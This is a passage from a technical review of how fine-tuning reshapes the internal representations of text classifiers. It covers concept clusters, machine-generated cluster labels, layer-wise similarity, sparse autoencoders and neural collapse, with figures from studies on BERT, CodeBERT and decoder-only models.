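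Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, gave ChatGPT the list of words in each group and asked it for a label. Human judges found 90.7% of the labels acceptable and rated 75.1% of those as accurate, or about 68% of all labels. The judges agreed only weakly on which labels were accurate.

ChatGPT's errors matter more here than the average. It tended to miss groups held together by grammar. Its content filter also refused lists of slurs, which is a problem for studying toxicity classifiers because some groups aligned with the toxic class contain slurs. ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 groups that people had found uninterpretable. It may have spotted patterns that the people missed, but a system asked for a name will usually supply one, so without a further test these 21 names are weak evidence that the groups mean anything.

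Ersoy and colleagues used the same approach for their text and speech models. In their prompt, they ask for a short label for a list of words and do not offer "no common theme" as an answer. They also leave out the sentences the words came from, which is a serious problem for sentiment. If a fine-tuned network grouped "compelling", "funny" and "fresh" because they all came from reviews like "not funny" and "least compelling", the list alone would look like praise, and the label would be the opposite of the class.

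*BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, uses a more careful naming procedure. It first asks the naming model whether the words and their contexts form a coherent group, and only then asks for a label. In a second round, the model is given the label with the examples and can keep the label, replace it or reject the group. The researchers still had to rewrite some labels by hand and discard others.

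The naming model should not be given the class label either. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* initially included the classifier's prediction in its ChatGPT prompt, but removed it because ChatGPT explained how the group supported the prediction whether or not the prediction was right.

A better test is to check what the name predicts. If a group is "praise for acting", new sentences that praise acting should fall into it, even when they word the praise differently. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this idea to automatic labels for a language model's features, by keeping a text's meaning and changing its wording, language or script. People should also be part of the test, since one language model may rate another's fluent but empty label highly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which used an automated system to build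 a library of over 33,000 concepts, added a human study for this reason. Even a perfect naming method can't fix a bad group, as *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) also points out for research papers. For class-aligned concepts, machine-made names are a reasonable guide to which groups to read first, but they can't replace reading them.

### When no group matches

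A network may represent a category even if no group matches it, because clustering separates vectors by their largest differences. By Ward's formula from the previous section, splitting n vectors into two equal halves whose centres are a distance d apart lowers the total spread by n × d² / 4. If positive and negative texts lie 10 apart and fearful and angry texts lie 2 apart, separating positive from negative lowers the spread 25 times as much as separating fear from anger, for the same n. With few groups, the algorithm will therefore separate positive from negative and leave fear and anger together, even if the difference between fear and anger is perfectly regular.

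Emotion in language models shows the same pattern. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven chat models with about 1 to 9 billion weights, without fine-tuning them for emotion. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked the model to identify the emotion in each comment, took the vector at the last position of each prompt, and ran K-means on these vectors.

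With 28 groups, the clustering agreed poorly with the 28 labels. The best layers scored between 0.17 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. When Iyer and colleagues varied the number of groups, two gave the clearest separation in every model, roughly dividing positive from negative emotion. After they paired each group with the sentiment it fitted best, the groups correctly classified 78% to 84% of positive and negative comments, averaged over the two classes.

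Linear probes trained on the clustered vectors recovered the 28 labels with an F1 score of 0.36 to 0.40, averaged over the labels so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get only a few hundredths. The vectors therefore contained a good deal of information about specific emotions, even though emotions such as fear and anger didn't form separate clusters. This may be partly because the data include 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 labelled as grief, and giving 39 comments their own cluster would do little to reduce the error that k-means minimizes.

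The result also depends on the procedure. In the smallest model, averaging the vectors of the comment's words, instead of using the vector at the last position, cut the best agreement with the labels from 0.17 to 0.05. K-means reliably grouped related emotions such as fear and nervousness, but a bottom-up method with a different distance measure did so much less reliably. Iyer and colleagues stress that neither clusters nor probes show which distinctions a model uses when it writes an answer.

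The base model's score was zero for BERT, but it may not be for every model. A modern chat model asked about emotion already separates positive from negative fairly well before any fine-tuning for the task, so a study of its fine-tuned version would need the control even more. The θ-alignment rule could miss this separation, because groups that are about 80% right fall well short of a 90% or 95% threshold.

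The other is that a classifier can distinguish its classes even when none of its word groups align with them. Durrani and colleagues found no class-aligned groups in networks fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports 88% accuracy for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task. The model's head receives only the final summary vector, so that vector must encode the class, however the words are grouped.

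## What changes inside a text classifier during fine-tuning?

In 2022, Durrani and colleagues tracked latent concepts through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT separately for sentiment (SST-2), hate speech and MNLI, which made nine classifiers. BERT and XLM-R have separate weights for each of their twelve layers, while ALBERT applies a single set of layer weights twelve times. In each layer, the team matched the 600 groups first to the base model's groups, then to grammatical categories, and finally to the output classes.

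### How many of the old groups survive

A group of word occurrences in the fine-tuned network matches a group in the base model if at least 95% of its occurrences are also in that base-model group. After fine-tuning on sentiment, the lowest layers have the most matches, and the number falls in higher layers until almost none remain at the top. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlap with the base model. In XLM-R, some groups from the base model's upper layers appear in lower layers after fine-tuning.

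Durrani and colleagues attribute ALBERT's losses to its shared weights. Training can adjust BERT's last layer to classify sentiment while leaving the second layer nearly unchanged. ALBERT's layers all use the same weights, so adjusting the last layer also changes the early ones.

Even among the input vectors, which ignore context, only 52% of BERT's groups match, along with 46% of XLM-R's and 38% of ALBERT's. Durrani and colleagues conclude from the imperfect overlap in the lower layers that every layer changes substantially. But the clustering probably causes part of the mismatch. With Ward's method, a small shift in a few vectors can change an early merge and the later merges that depend on it. Adding a little random noise to the base model's vectors and clustering them again would show how many groups survive when nothing important has changed, but the team doesn't report such a test.

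The paper's appendix provides a partial substitute by comparing each base model's layers with one another. Lower layers, up to about the fifth, share as many as 40% of their groups, while higher layers share less than 10%. Upper-layer groups are hard to match even before fine-tuning, so the lack of matches there afterward is weak evidence of how far the vectors moved. It also doesn't show what the new groups have in common.

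### Grammar fades, unless the task is grammar

In base BERT, up to 23% of a layer's groups match a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs or superlative adjectives, and these groups occur at every depth. After sentiment tuning, they remain in the lower and middle layers, but their share drops below 5% in the final layers.

The team also fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech. The share of matching groups then rose to about 84%, and the top six layers all came to follow the labels. So the groups in the upper layers follow the distinctions between a task's labels, and fine-tuning doesn't always damage grammatical information there.

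Three other ways of categorising words gave a similar result. Semantic tags mark kinds of meaning, such as colours or months, chunk tags mark the type of phrase a word belongs to, and CCG tags describe in detail how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of groups, over all layers, that match each scheme before and after sentiment tuning:

| Network | Semantic tags | Chunk tags | CCG tags |
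|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-R | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

BERT lost about a quarter of its matches, and ALBERT lost at least three quarters. BERT's losses look mild because the figures include the lower layers, which changed less.

A network can retain its knowledge of grammar even when fewer of its groups match grammatical categories. Durrani and colleagues cite 2020 probing studies by Merchant and colleagues and by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without making a network forget linguistic knowledge wholesale. Durrani and colleagues' own probes in 2021 found a decline in the final layers. The probing results are compatible with the drop in matching groups, because a probe can detect grammatical information too weak to shape the groups.

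### Groups that follow the output classes

After fine-tuning for sentiment or hate speech, all three networks had groups aligned with the output classes in their final layers, and in ALBERT these groups appeared from layer 3 onwards. This fits the other two comparisons, in which ALBERT also lost its old groups and its grammatical groups earliest.

Negative groups outnumber positive ones in BERT's last two layers, although slightly more than half of SST-2's training items are positive. In ALBERT, positive groups are more common. Durrani and colleagues thought the imbalance might reflect a bias in the predictions, so they ran all three classifiers on 37,000 sentences from a random corpus. BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-R 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%.

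The team saw a weak correlation with the number of negative groups but no clear evidence of a link, and they left the question open. ALBERT classified nearly two thirds of the sentences as negative even though most of its groups were positive, which counts against a simple link. Three classifiers are also too few to establish a correlation, and without correct labels for the sentences, we can't tell whether a 65% negative rate is biased or accurate. There is also little reason to expect a link, because Ward's method divides a widely scattered class into more groups than a compact one, and scatter has no obvious connection to how often a classifier predicts that class.

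Durrani and colleagues also used words from class-aligned groups to flip predictions. The later discussion of whether predictions depend on these groups covers that experiment.

### Why MNLI is different

Durrani and colleagues suggest that class-aligned groups are lacking on MNLI because the task depends on how two sentences relate, whereas single words often indicate sentiment or hate speech. A matching rule for MNLI might have to consider groups from both sentences together. They also point out that their method looks only at words and could miss phrases.

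The way MNLI was built makes a null result even more likely. Its writers usually wrote three second sentences for each first sentence, one for each label. For example, given "The museum opens at nine in the morning", a writer might add "The museum is closed at eight in the morning", which follows from it, "The museum opens at noon", which contradicts it, and "The museum is free on Sundays", which does neither. The word "museum" in the first sentence then occurs once under each label. Its three vectors will probably be very similar and land in the same group, and a group full of such words can't reach 95% for any label. The vectors would separate only if attention brought information about the label from the second sentence into the words of the first. SST-2 doesn't have this problem, because a word like "tedious" comes mostly from negative reviews.

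The missing groups are therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning on MNLI changes the network. The CLS vector is a better place to look for changes because it has to reflect both sentences.

### Blocks of similar layers

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared CLS vectors between layers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and a third network, ELECTRA, on twelve tasks, including SST-2, MNLI and reviews from the site Yelp. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two layers agree on which inputs are alike. Put the vectors from one layer in a table X, with one row per input, and those from the other layer in a table Y. After subtracting each column's average, the common linear version of CKA is

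CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose each layer had just one number per review, and one layer gave four reviews the values 1, 1, −1, −1, with praise first and complaints last. A layer with the values 10, 10, −10, −10 would score 1 against it, because scale doesn't matter. A layer that sorted the same reviews by length, with 1, −1, 1, −1, would score 0.

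Phang and colleagues studied a larger, 24-layer version of ALBERT. Before fine-tuning, neighbouring layers were similar, and the similarity faded gradually with distance. Fine-tuning replaced this pattern with two blocks. On RTE, a small task that resembles MNLI, the first ten or so layers were similar to one another, as were the last fourteen, but the two blocks differed sharply. The later block resembled no layer of the original model, but it did resemble the later block of another ALBERT fine-tuned separately on RTE, so the change isn't an accident of one training run.

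RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the two blocks on nearly all the tasks. The lack of class-aligned groups on MNLI likely comes from analyzing words rather than CLS vectors, since the CLS vectors changed a lot on RTE, a very similar task.

If the later layers are so similar, some of them may be unnecessary. Phang and colleagues passed the CLS vector from an intermediate layer straight to the existing head, with no further training. A RoBERTa classifier for Yelp reviews scored 95.5 with the vector from layer 8, skipping the top four layers, compared with 96.1 for the full network. Vectors from the base model did much worse at every layer, even with a newly trained head, so fine-tuning must have changed the layers below the top too.

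This affects how to interpret the cluster counts. If a classifier's prediction is largely fixed by layer 8 and the remaining layers pass it on, then class-aligned groups in layers 10, 11 and 12 are close to one finding repeated three times. Phang and colleagues studied CLS vectors and Durrani and colleagues studied mostly words, so nobody has confirmed that the groups follow this pattern.

ELECTRA is an exception, because its later layers mostly differed from one another, with only faint blocks of similar layers on a few tasks such as SST-2 and Yelp. Removing almost any number of top layers ruined its performance unless Phang and colleagues retrained the head, and even then performance fell quickly. They suspect the cause is its pre-training, in which ELECTRA only decides whether each word is original or a replacement, instead of picking missing words from a whole vocabulary. Durrani and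 colleagues didn't test ELECTRA, but its class-aligned groups, if it has any, may be confined to the very top layers.

The task also matters. When Phang and colleagues skipped consecutive layers in the middle of RoBERTa, performance on MNLI and RTE dropped sharply beyond two layers, while performance on SST-2 stayed high until they skipped three or four. Judging how two sentences relate seems to take more steps than judging whether a review is favourable.

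*SliceFine* (2025), which trained only a small slice of a network's weights, found another difference between tasks. On SST-2 and on CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the upper layers drifted from the base model, and drifted further with larger slices. On MRPC and QQP, which involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, even the final layer stayed close to the base model. Phang and colleagues trained all the weights and found large changes on nearly every task. A study may therefore find little change because it trained few weights, or because the base model was already well prepared for the task.

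### Sparse autoencoders on BERT

Clustering and CKA can both miss a feature that varies with sentiment but accounts for little of the distance between vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few active features out of a large set, is better suited to finding one. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, applied it to BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, star ratings for the Spotify app and news headlines, with about 25,000 items each. For layers 3, 6 and 12, Nadipalli trained autoencoders with 1,024 features on vectors from the base model and the fine-tuned one. The training minimised

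loss = reconstruction error + 0.001 × Σ_i |f_i|

where f_i is the activity of feature i. The second term pushes most features towards zero. Nadipalli then picked the three features in each layer whose activity varied most and looked at how they responded to selected sentences.

At layer 12 of the fine-tuned film-review model, one feature responded strongly to a sentence calling a plot predictable and the acting terrible, and hardly at all to a matching sentence of praise. In the base model, the same feature responded about equally to most words in both sentences. At layer 6, fine-tuning shifted activity towards the CLS and separator tokens and punctuation. At layer 3, features in the base model responded mostly to prepositions, articles and similar words. After fine-tuning, they responded to "cast", "plot" and "director", with a strength that varied with sentiment.

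The layer 3 result seems to conflict with the cluster study, where BERT's class-aligned groups appear only in the final layers. Both could be right, because a feature can track sentiment in layers where sentiment does not yet dominate the distances between vectors. But the evidence for sentiment in early layers is weak, because "terrible" is negative in any context and a feature that responds to it may reflect the word alone. A stronger test would use neutral words, such as "director", in otherwise similar positive and negative reviews.

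Nadipalli's study is largely qualitative. Nadipalli examined three of 1,024 features per layer on a handful of sentences and didn't count how many features follow the output class. Choosing the features that vary most also favours ones that separate the classes. The base and fine-tuned models have separate autoencoders, so a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other, and some apparent changes may come from training a second autoencoder.

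Nadipalli also compared the average vector at each layer before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity started at about 1.0, declined gradually across the layers, and dropped noticeably after layer 10, most steeply for news topics. This agrees with the other studies on where the change is largest. However, the measure could miss the kind of change that produces class-aligned groups. If fine-tuning moved praise in one direction and complaints equally far in the opposite direction, the average would stay the same.

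### CodeBERT and three programming tasks

Programs are a useful test because a parser can assign every token an exact grammatical role. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, studied CodeBERT, a BERT-style network pre-trained on code. They fine-tuned it to label each token's grammatical role, to detect programs that won't compile, and to identify the programming language. They then used K-means to form 350 groups in the last layer and matched them to the parser's tags. At a 90% threshold, they report:

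| CodeBERT | Groups that match a tag | Different tags found | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 328 | 36 | 50.0% | 0.72 |
| Tuned for token roles | 341 | 55 | 76.4% | 0.87 |
| Tuned for compile errors | 306 | 25 | 34.7% | 0.61 |
| Tuned for programming language | 295 | 21 | 12.7% | 0.49 |

The score averages the alignment and coverage from the previous section. Sharma and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a shift from syntax towards more abstract concepts that is strongest for language identification.

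Part of that last drop comes from how they measured it. If 36 tags make up 50% of the list, the list has 72 tags, and the figures for token roles and compile errors give the same total. For language identification, 21 tags make up only 12.7%, which implies a list of about 165. Sharma and colleagues note that the tags for this task come from all six languages. If the 21 tags all belonged to the original list of 72, coverage would be 29% and the score 0.57, so the longer list would account for about a third of the fall from 0.72.

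The rest is also hard to interpret, because the groups for language identification came from a different set of programs, written in six languages. The team found groups that span languages, such as one that joins the keywords for defining a function in JavaScript and Python. If the parsers for two languages use different tags for the same role, such a group matches neither tag, even if it is coherent. Running the pre-trained CodeBERT on the same programs would settle this, but Sharma and colleagues don't report that comparison. The compile-error result isn't affected by a longer tag list, and its drop is modest, from 328 matching groups to 306.

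They also give inconsistent counts of the groups without a match. They write that only two or three remain unaligned after tuning for language identification, but their table lists 42, 55 or 77, depending on the threshold. The sentence points to a chart of labels that a language model assigned to describe what the code does, so the smaller number may refer to those labels. The table is the better guide for grammatical tags.

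In a second network, UniXcoder, only 96 of 350 groups matched a tag before fine-tuning. This rose to 343 after tuning for token roles, 248 for compile errors and 227 for language identification. Tasks that lowered grammatical alignment in CodeBERT raised it in UniXcoder, so the direction of change depends on how well the base model was aligned to begin with. In both networks, nearly all groups matched the labels after tuning for token roles, much as BERT's did when Durrani and colleagues tuned it for parts of speech.

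Sharma and colleagues don't count groups whose tokens all come from one programming language, which would be equivalent to a positive or negative group. But in one suggestive example they show, a "<" that mattered to a prediction fell in a group for the "<?" that opens a block of PHP, rather than in a group for comparison signs.

### Decoder-only models

Developers now often build classifiers from decoder-only models, the type behind most chat assistants, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes a method that freezes the original weights and trains only two additions: a small head that reads a single vector for the whole input, and some small matrices called LoRA adapters. This lets developers fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on one 24 GB graphics card. The BERT studies trained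 every weight, so their results may not apply to classifiers trained this way.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of four decoder-only models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question answering and translation. Measured by CKA, the base and fine-tuned versions differed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, for every model and task. They also passed each layer's vectors through the model's output head to test how well the correct answer could be decoded at that layer. Early layers did poorly before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came in later layers.

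The layers that changed most were often not the ones that contributed most to the answers. Li and colleagues estimated each connection's contribution by masking key words in the input, such as "tedious", and observing the effect. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and their location was only weakly related to how much each layer changed. A large change in the last layers therefore doesn't show that classification happens there.

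The last layers don't always change most. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), a Llama 3.2 Vision model fine-tuned to judge the depth of floodwater in photographs changed most in layers 13 to 22 of 40. Linear probes detected the information about depth in later layers, 23 to 38. This task involves images, so the result may not carry over to a sentiment classifier. But *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) links the layers most open to change to points where representations shift abruptly from one layer to the next, and these needn't be at the top.

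Larger models also differ in what they encode before fine-tuning. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found strong sentiment cues inside a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors did much better than prompting the model. Fine-tuning such a model for sentiment may mostly sharpen an existing division, as with the chat models that Iyer and colleagues studied.

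None of these studies compares the number of class-aligned groups in a decoder-only model before and after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues extracted latent concepts from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, but they prompted these models to classify and fine-tuned only BERT and RoBERTa. Sharma and colleagues included only the released version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a decoder-only code model. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports the share of one-class groups for Llama2-chat, but without a before-and-after comparison.

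A decoder-only classifier should have fewer class-aligned groups of words than BERT, even if it is equally accurate, because it computes each word's vector without access to the words that follow. The two versions of the Roger Dodger sentence are identical up to "most" or "least", so "Roger" has the same vector at every layer in the praise and in the complaint, whereas BERT's vectors for it can differ. A fair comparison would use the last token of each input, where the decoder-only model has processed the whole sentence.

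## Why do the final layers sort inputs by class?

Inputs form class-aligned groups in the final layers of a fine-tuned classifier largely because of how it is trained. A short calculation shows how the loss pushes each input's last representation to one side or the other, depending on its label.

### The pull on the last representation

Call the vector that enters the head h, the head's weights W (one row per class) and the predicted probabilities p. The correct answer, y, is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the right class. For the scores, the gradient of this loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) is p − y. The scores are W times h, so by the chain rule the gradient for h is

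∂loss/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

Training moves against the gradient, so the push on h is Wᵀ(y − p).

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a positive review a probability of 0.7 of being positive. Then y − p is 0.3 for the positive class and −0.3 for the negative class, and the push on h is

0.3 × (w_pos − w_neg)

where w_pos and w_neg are the two rows of W. If a negative review gets the same 0.7, the push is 0.7 in the opposite direction. All reviews therefore get a push along the same line. The label determines which way it points, and the error in the prediction determines how strong it is.

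With vectors of two numbers, let w_pos be (1, 0) and w_neg be (−1, 0). A positive review at h = (0.42, 5) has scores of 0.42 and −0.42, which give the positive class a probability of 0.7. The push is (0.6, 0). Half of it moves h to (0.72, 5), which raises the probability to 0.81 and leaves the second number unchanged. In a real BERT vector, the push acts along one line and doesn't change the vector's components in the 767 directions at right angles to it, so differences between positive reviews can persist in those directions.

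The same training step also changes the head. For the positive review at 0.7, it adds a multiple of 0.3 × h to w_pos and subtracts it from w_neg. Each row of the head and the vectors of its class therefore move towards each other. The factor of 0.3 shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, but it is still 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, so the movement continues after the classifier gets every training example right.

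The formula gives the direction of change in h that would lower the loss fastest. But training changes h only by updating weights that all inputs share, so the vector for a given input may not move exactly in that direction.

### Why the effect fades further down

The gradient for a lower layer is the gradient from the layer above multiplied by a matrix that describes how the upper layer's output responds to its input. Each BERT layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so part of the gradient passes directly to the layer below. The gradient therefore reaches the lower layers, but two things limit its effect on how their vectors are arranged.

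The final layers sort inputs by class partly because little processing remains after them. Only the classification head follows the last layer, and it can separate classes only if they already lie on different sides of a flat boundary. In a twelve-layer model, a vector at layer 4 still has eight layers ahead of it, and these can separate classes that are still mixed. The second reason is that the effects of weight changes accumulate from layer to layer. The layer 12 vector reflects changes in all twelve layers, whereas the layer 2 vector reflects changes only in the first two and in the input vectors. ALBERT, whose layers share their weights, fits this explanation, since its class-aligned groups start much earlier than BERT's.

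Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, averaged the training vectors of each class at each layer, assigned every input to the class with the nearest average, and counted how often this disagreed with the network's own prediction. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the disagreement on test images fell from 53% after the first block of layers to 41%, 26% and 10% after the next three, and to 0.4% just before the head. They report that disagreement also falls with depth in BERT fine-tuned on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Similarly, Rangamani et al. (2023), in *Feature Learning in Deep Classifiers Through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, found that in trained networks the spread within classes shrinks with depth relative to the spread between them.

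The RTE result is consistent with the missing word groups on MNLI because the nearest-average test is much easier to pass than the 95% rule. The test requires the class averages to differ, but the vectors around each average can still be widely scattered.

### How ordinary words come to carry the label

The formula covers only the vector that enters the head. In BERT this is the CLS vector, so the gradient for the last-layer vectors of all other tokens is exactly zero. Yet cluster studies mostly group the vectors of those other tokens, and find that they sort by class. The architecture suggests two reasons for this.

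The first reason is that all positions share weights. Layer 12 uses the same matrices to compute its result for CLS, "compelling" and "the". If training changes these matrices so that a review full of praise moves the CLS vector towards the positive side, any word that attends to the same praise will get a similar addition to its vector. Words that attend mainly to something else will get a smaller addition.

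The second reason is that the CLS token collects information from the word vectors. Suppose it gives "compelling" a tenth of its attention in layer 12. Roughly a tenth of the gradient on the CLS vector then reaches the layer 11 vector of "compelling", through the matrices that attention applies to that vector. Training therefore favours layer 11 word vectors that carry usable information about the label. Layer 12 adds its result to these vectors, so much of that information remains in the final word vectors, even though the classification head never uses it there.

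Many classifiers, including most speech classifiers, average the vectors of all n positions before the head. Each position then gets a direct push of

Wᵀ(y − p) / n

When a classifier averages over a recording with 200 frames, each frame receives 1/200 of the total gradient, in the same direction, even if it contains only silence. Averaging should therefore spread information about the label more evenly across positions than a CLS head does.

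This explanation is derived from the architecture and still needs testing. Two studies come close to testing it directly in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the standard vision transformer, took the CLS token from text transformers.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) took a network whose classification head had been trained only on the CLS vector and applied that head, unchanged, to the last-layer vector of each patch. The full network classified 84.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Using a single patch's vector instead gave 75.8% accuracy on average and 80.2% at the best patch position, whereas random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Ghiasi and colleagues explain that the network treats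 the CLS token like any other position, so the last layer does the same thing for every position as it does for CLS.

They also tried inserting the CLS token only at layer 12, with the same starting vector for every image. The network still classified 78.6% of images correctly. Together, the patch vectors at layer 11 must therefore have carried most of the class information, as the second reason requires.

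*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports contrary evidence for networks with CLS heads. It trained a new classifier on the vectors at each position, using ten images per class. When the network had been trained with a CLS head, classifiers using single patches had low accuracy even in the upper layers, and the patches' vectors still mostly reflected their own part of the image. Single patches worked well in a network trained with averaging, and in its highest layer one patch was about as good as all of them pooled.

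Ghiasi and colleagues note the conflict but don't resolve it. The networks differed in patch size, and ten images per class are few for training a classifier to tell 1,000 classes apart, so a weak score could mean that the information was present but hard to learn. The prediction about averaging looks sound. With a CLS head, whether the label spreads to other positions seems to depend on the network. Durrani and colleagues found class-aligned word groups in BERT, so it does spread in text. Applying a sentiment classifier's head to each word's last-layer vector would show how far.

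The choice between a CLS head and averaging also complicates comparisons between classifiers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* found that the two work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate, so two classifiers with the same accuracy could differ a lot in their number of class-aligned word groups just because only one of them averages.

### Neural collapse

If training continues after the classifier gets every training example right, the small remaining updates add up. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied their cumulative effect in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three families of image networks on seven datasets with equal class sizes, for 300 or 350 passes over the data, and found four regularities that they collectively called neural collapse.

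In the table, μ_c is the average last-layer vector of class c, μ_G is the overall average, and C is the number of classes. M is the matrix with one row, μ_c − μ_G, for each class, and b_c is a constant that the head adds to the score of class c.

| | What happens | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The vectors of each class shrink towards their average | Σ_W → 0 |
| NC2 | The class averages become equally distant from the overall average and spread out evenly around it | cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1) |
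| NC3 | The head's rows line up with the class averages | W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4 | The head picks the class with the nearest average | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ |

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples. To measure NC1, researchers compare it with Σ_B, the covariance of the class averages around the overall average:

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

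The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like an inverse but ignores directions in which the class averages don't differ. Suppose each review is represented by one number, with positive reviews at 1, 5 and 9 and negative ones at −1, −5 and −9. The variance is 10.7 within classes and 25 between them, so NC1 is 10.7/25/2, or about 0.21. If the positive reviews move to 4, 5 and 6 and the negative ones to −4, −5 and −6, NC1 falls to about 0.013.

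With two equally large classes, the overall average is the midpoint between the two class averages. Then

μ_pos − μ_G = (μ_pos − μ_neg)/2 = −(μ_neg − μ_G)

so the two averages lie exactly opposite each other and their cosine is −1, as NC2 requires. But this holds for any two equal groups of vectors, even before training. For a balanced sentiment classifier, NC2 is therefore no evidence of anything. It has content from three classes upwards, where the averages must form an equilateral triangle.

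With two classes, NC1 also measures scatter in only one direction, because the class averages differ only in that direction and the pseudo-inverse drops the rest. NC1 can therefore be near zero while positive reviews remain widely scattered in the other 767 directions.

In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, all four measures moved towards collapse and kept doing so after training error had effectively reached zero. Test accuracy usually rose over the same period, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell in two of the three ImageNet networks.

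The shape of the loss partly explains why the final layers sort inputs by class. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the theory, including a proof that replacing all the outputs of a class with their average never raises the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the margin, the positive score minus the negative score, is 0 for one positive review and 4 for another. Their losses are 0.69 and 0.02, an average of 0.36. If both margins were 2, the average would be 0.13. Evening out the margins lowers the average loss because raising the low margin reduces the loss more than lowering the high margin by the same amount increases it.

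That argument concerns the scores, and spread in directions that don't affect them leaves the loss unchanged, so theorists usually add a penalty or limit on the size of weights or vectors. Many of them also treat the last-layer vectors as free variables, which leaves the input texts or images out of the problem. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to full networks, including transformers. Garrod and Keating, in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, show that collapse across several layers at once is generally not the best solution under cross-entropy, though it is more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives. They argue that this is why experiments find it so often. None of these results shows how close to collapse a network gets after three passes over the data.

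### Do fine-tuned text classifiers collapse?

Fine-tuning usually doesn't meet the conditions for collapse, which *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists as balanced classes, noise-free labels and training past zero error. Sentiment and toxicity labels are noisy, and Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only three passes over the data. NC1 did fall in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) as small transformers learned to predict the next token, but they trained for 10,000 passes.

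In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse in BERT-base. They expected to find it because they thought it might explain why retraining only the head makes classifiers fairer to small groups. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and on MultiNLI (MNLI). NC1 fell during the first few passes and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. MNLI has balanced classes, so class imbalance can't fully explain the plateau.

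This is good evidence against full collapse, but it probably doesn't rule out collapse of the CLS vector alone. Hill and colleagues list 168,960 numbers per input for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, which equal 220 × 768 and 128 × 768, so they seem to have joined the vectors of all token positions into one long vector. The CLS vector could have collapsed while variation among the words kept the measure high. For cluster studies, the joined vector may be more relevant than the CLS vector, since most of the vectors they group belong to ordinary words.

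Ben-Shaul and Dekel's BERT runs suggest another reason why collapse may be rare in practice. They trained for ten passes over the training data, long enough to reach the terminal phase, which they defined for text as 98.5% training accuracy. The best test score came before that phase on all four text tasks, including SST-2, but during it on all five image datasets. An engineer who keeps the version with the best test score would therefore usually keep a text classifier that had not had time to collapse.

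Feng (2024), in *A Geometric and Topological View on Deep Learning Language Models*, reports collapse in text classification. Feng deliberately kept training a convolutional network after it reached zero error, so the result shows that collapse can occur with text but is weak evidence about BERT after ordinary fine-tuning.

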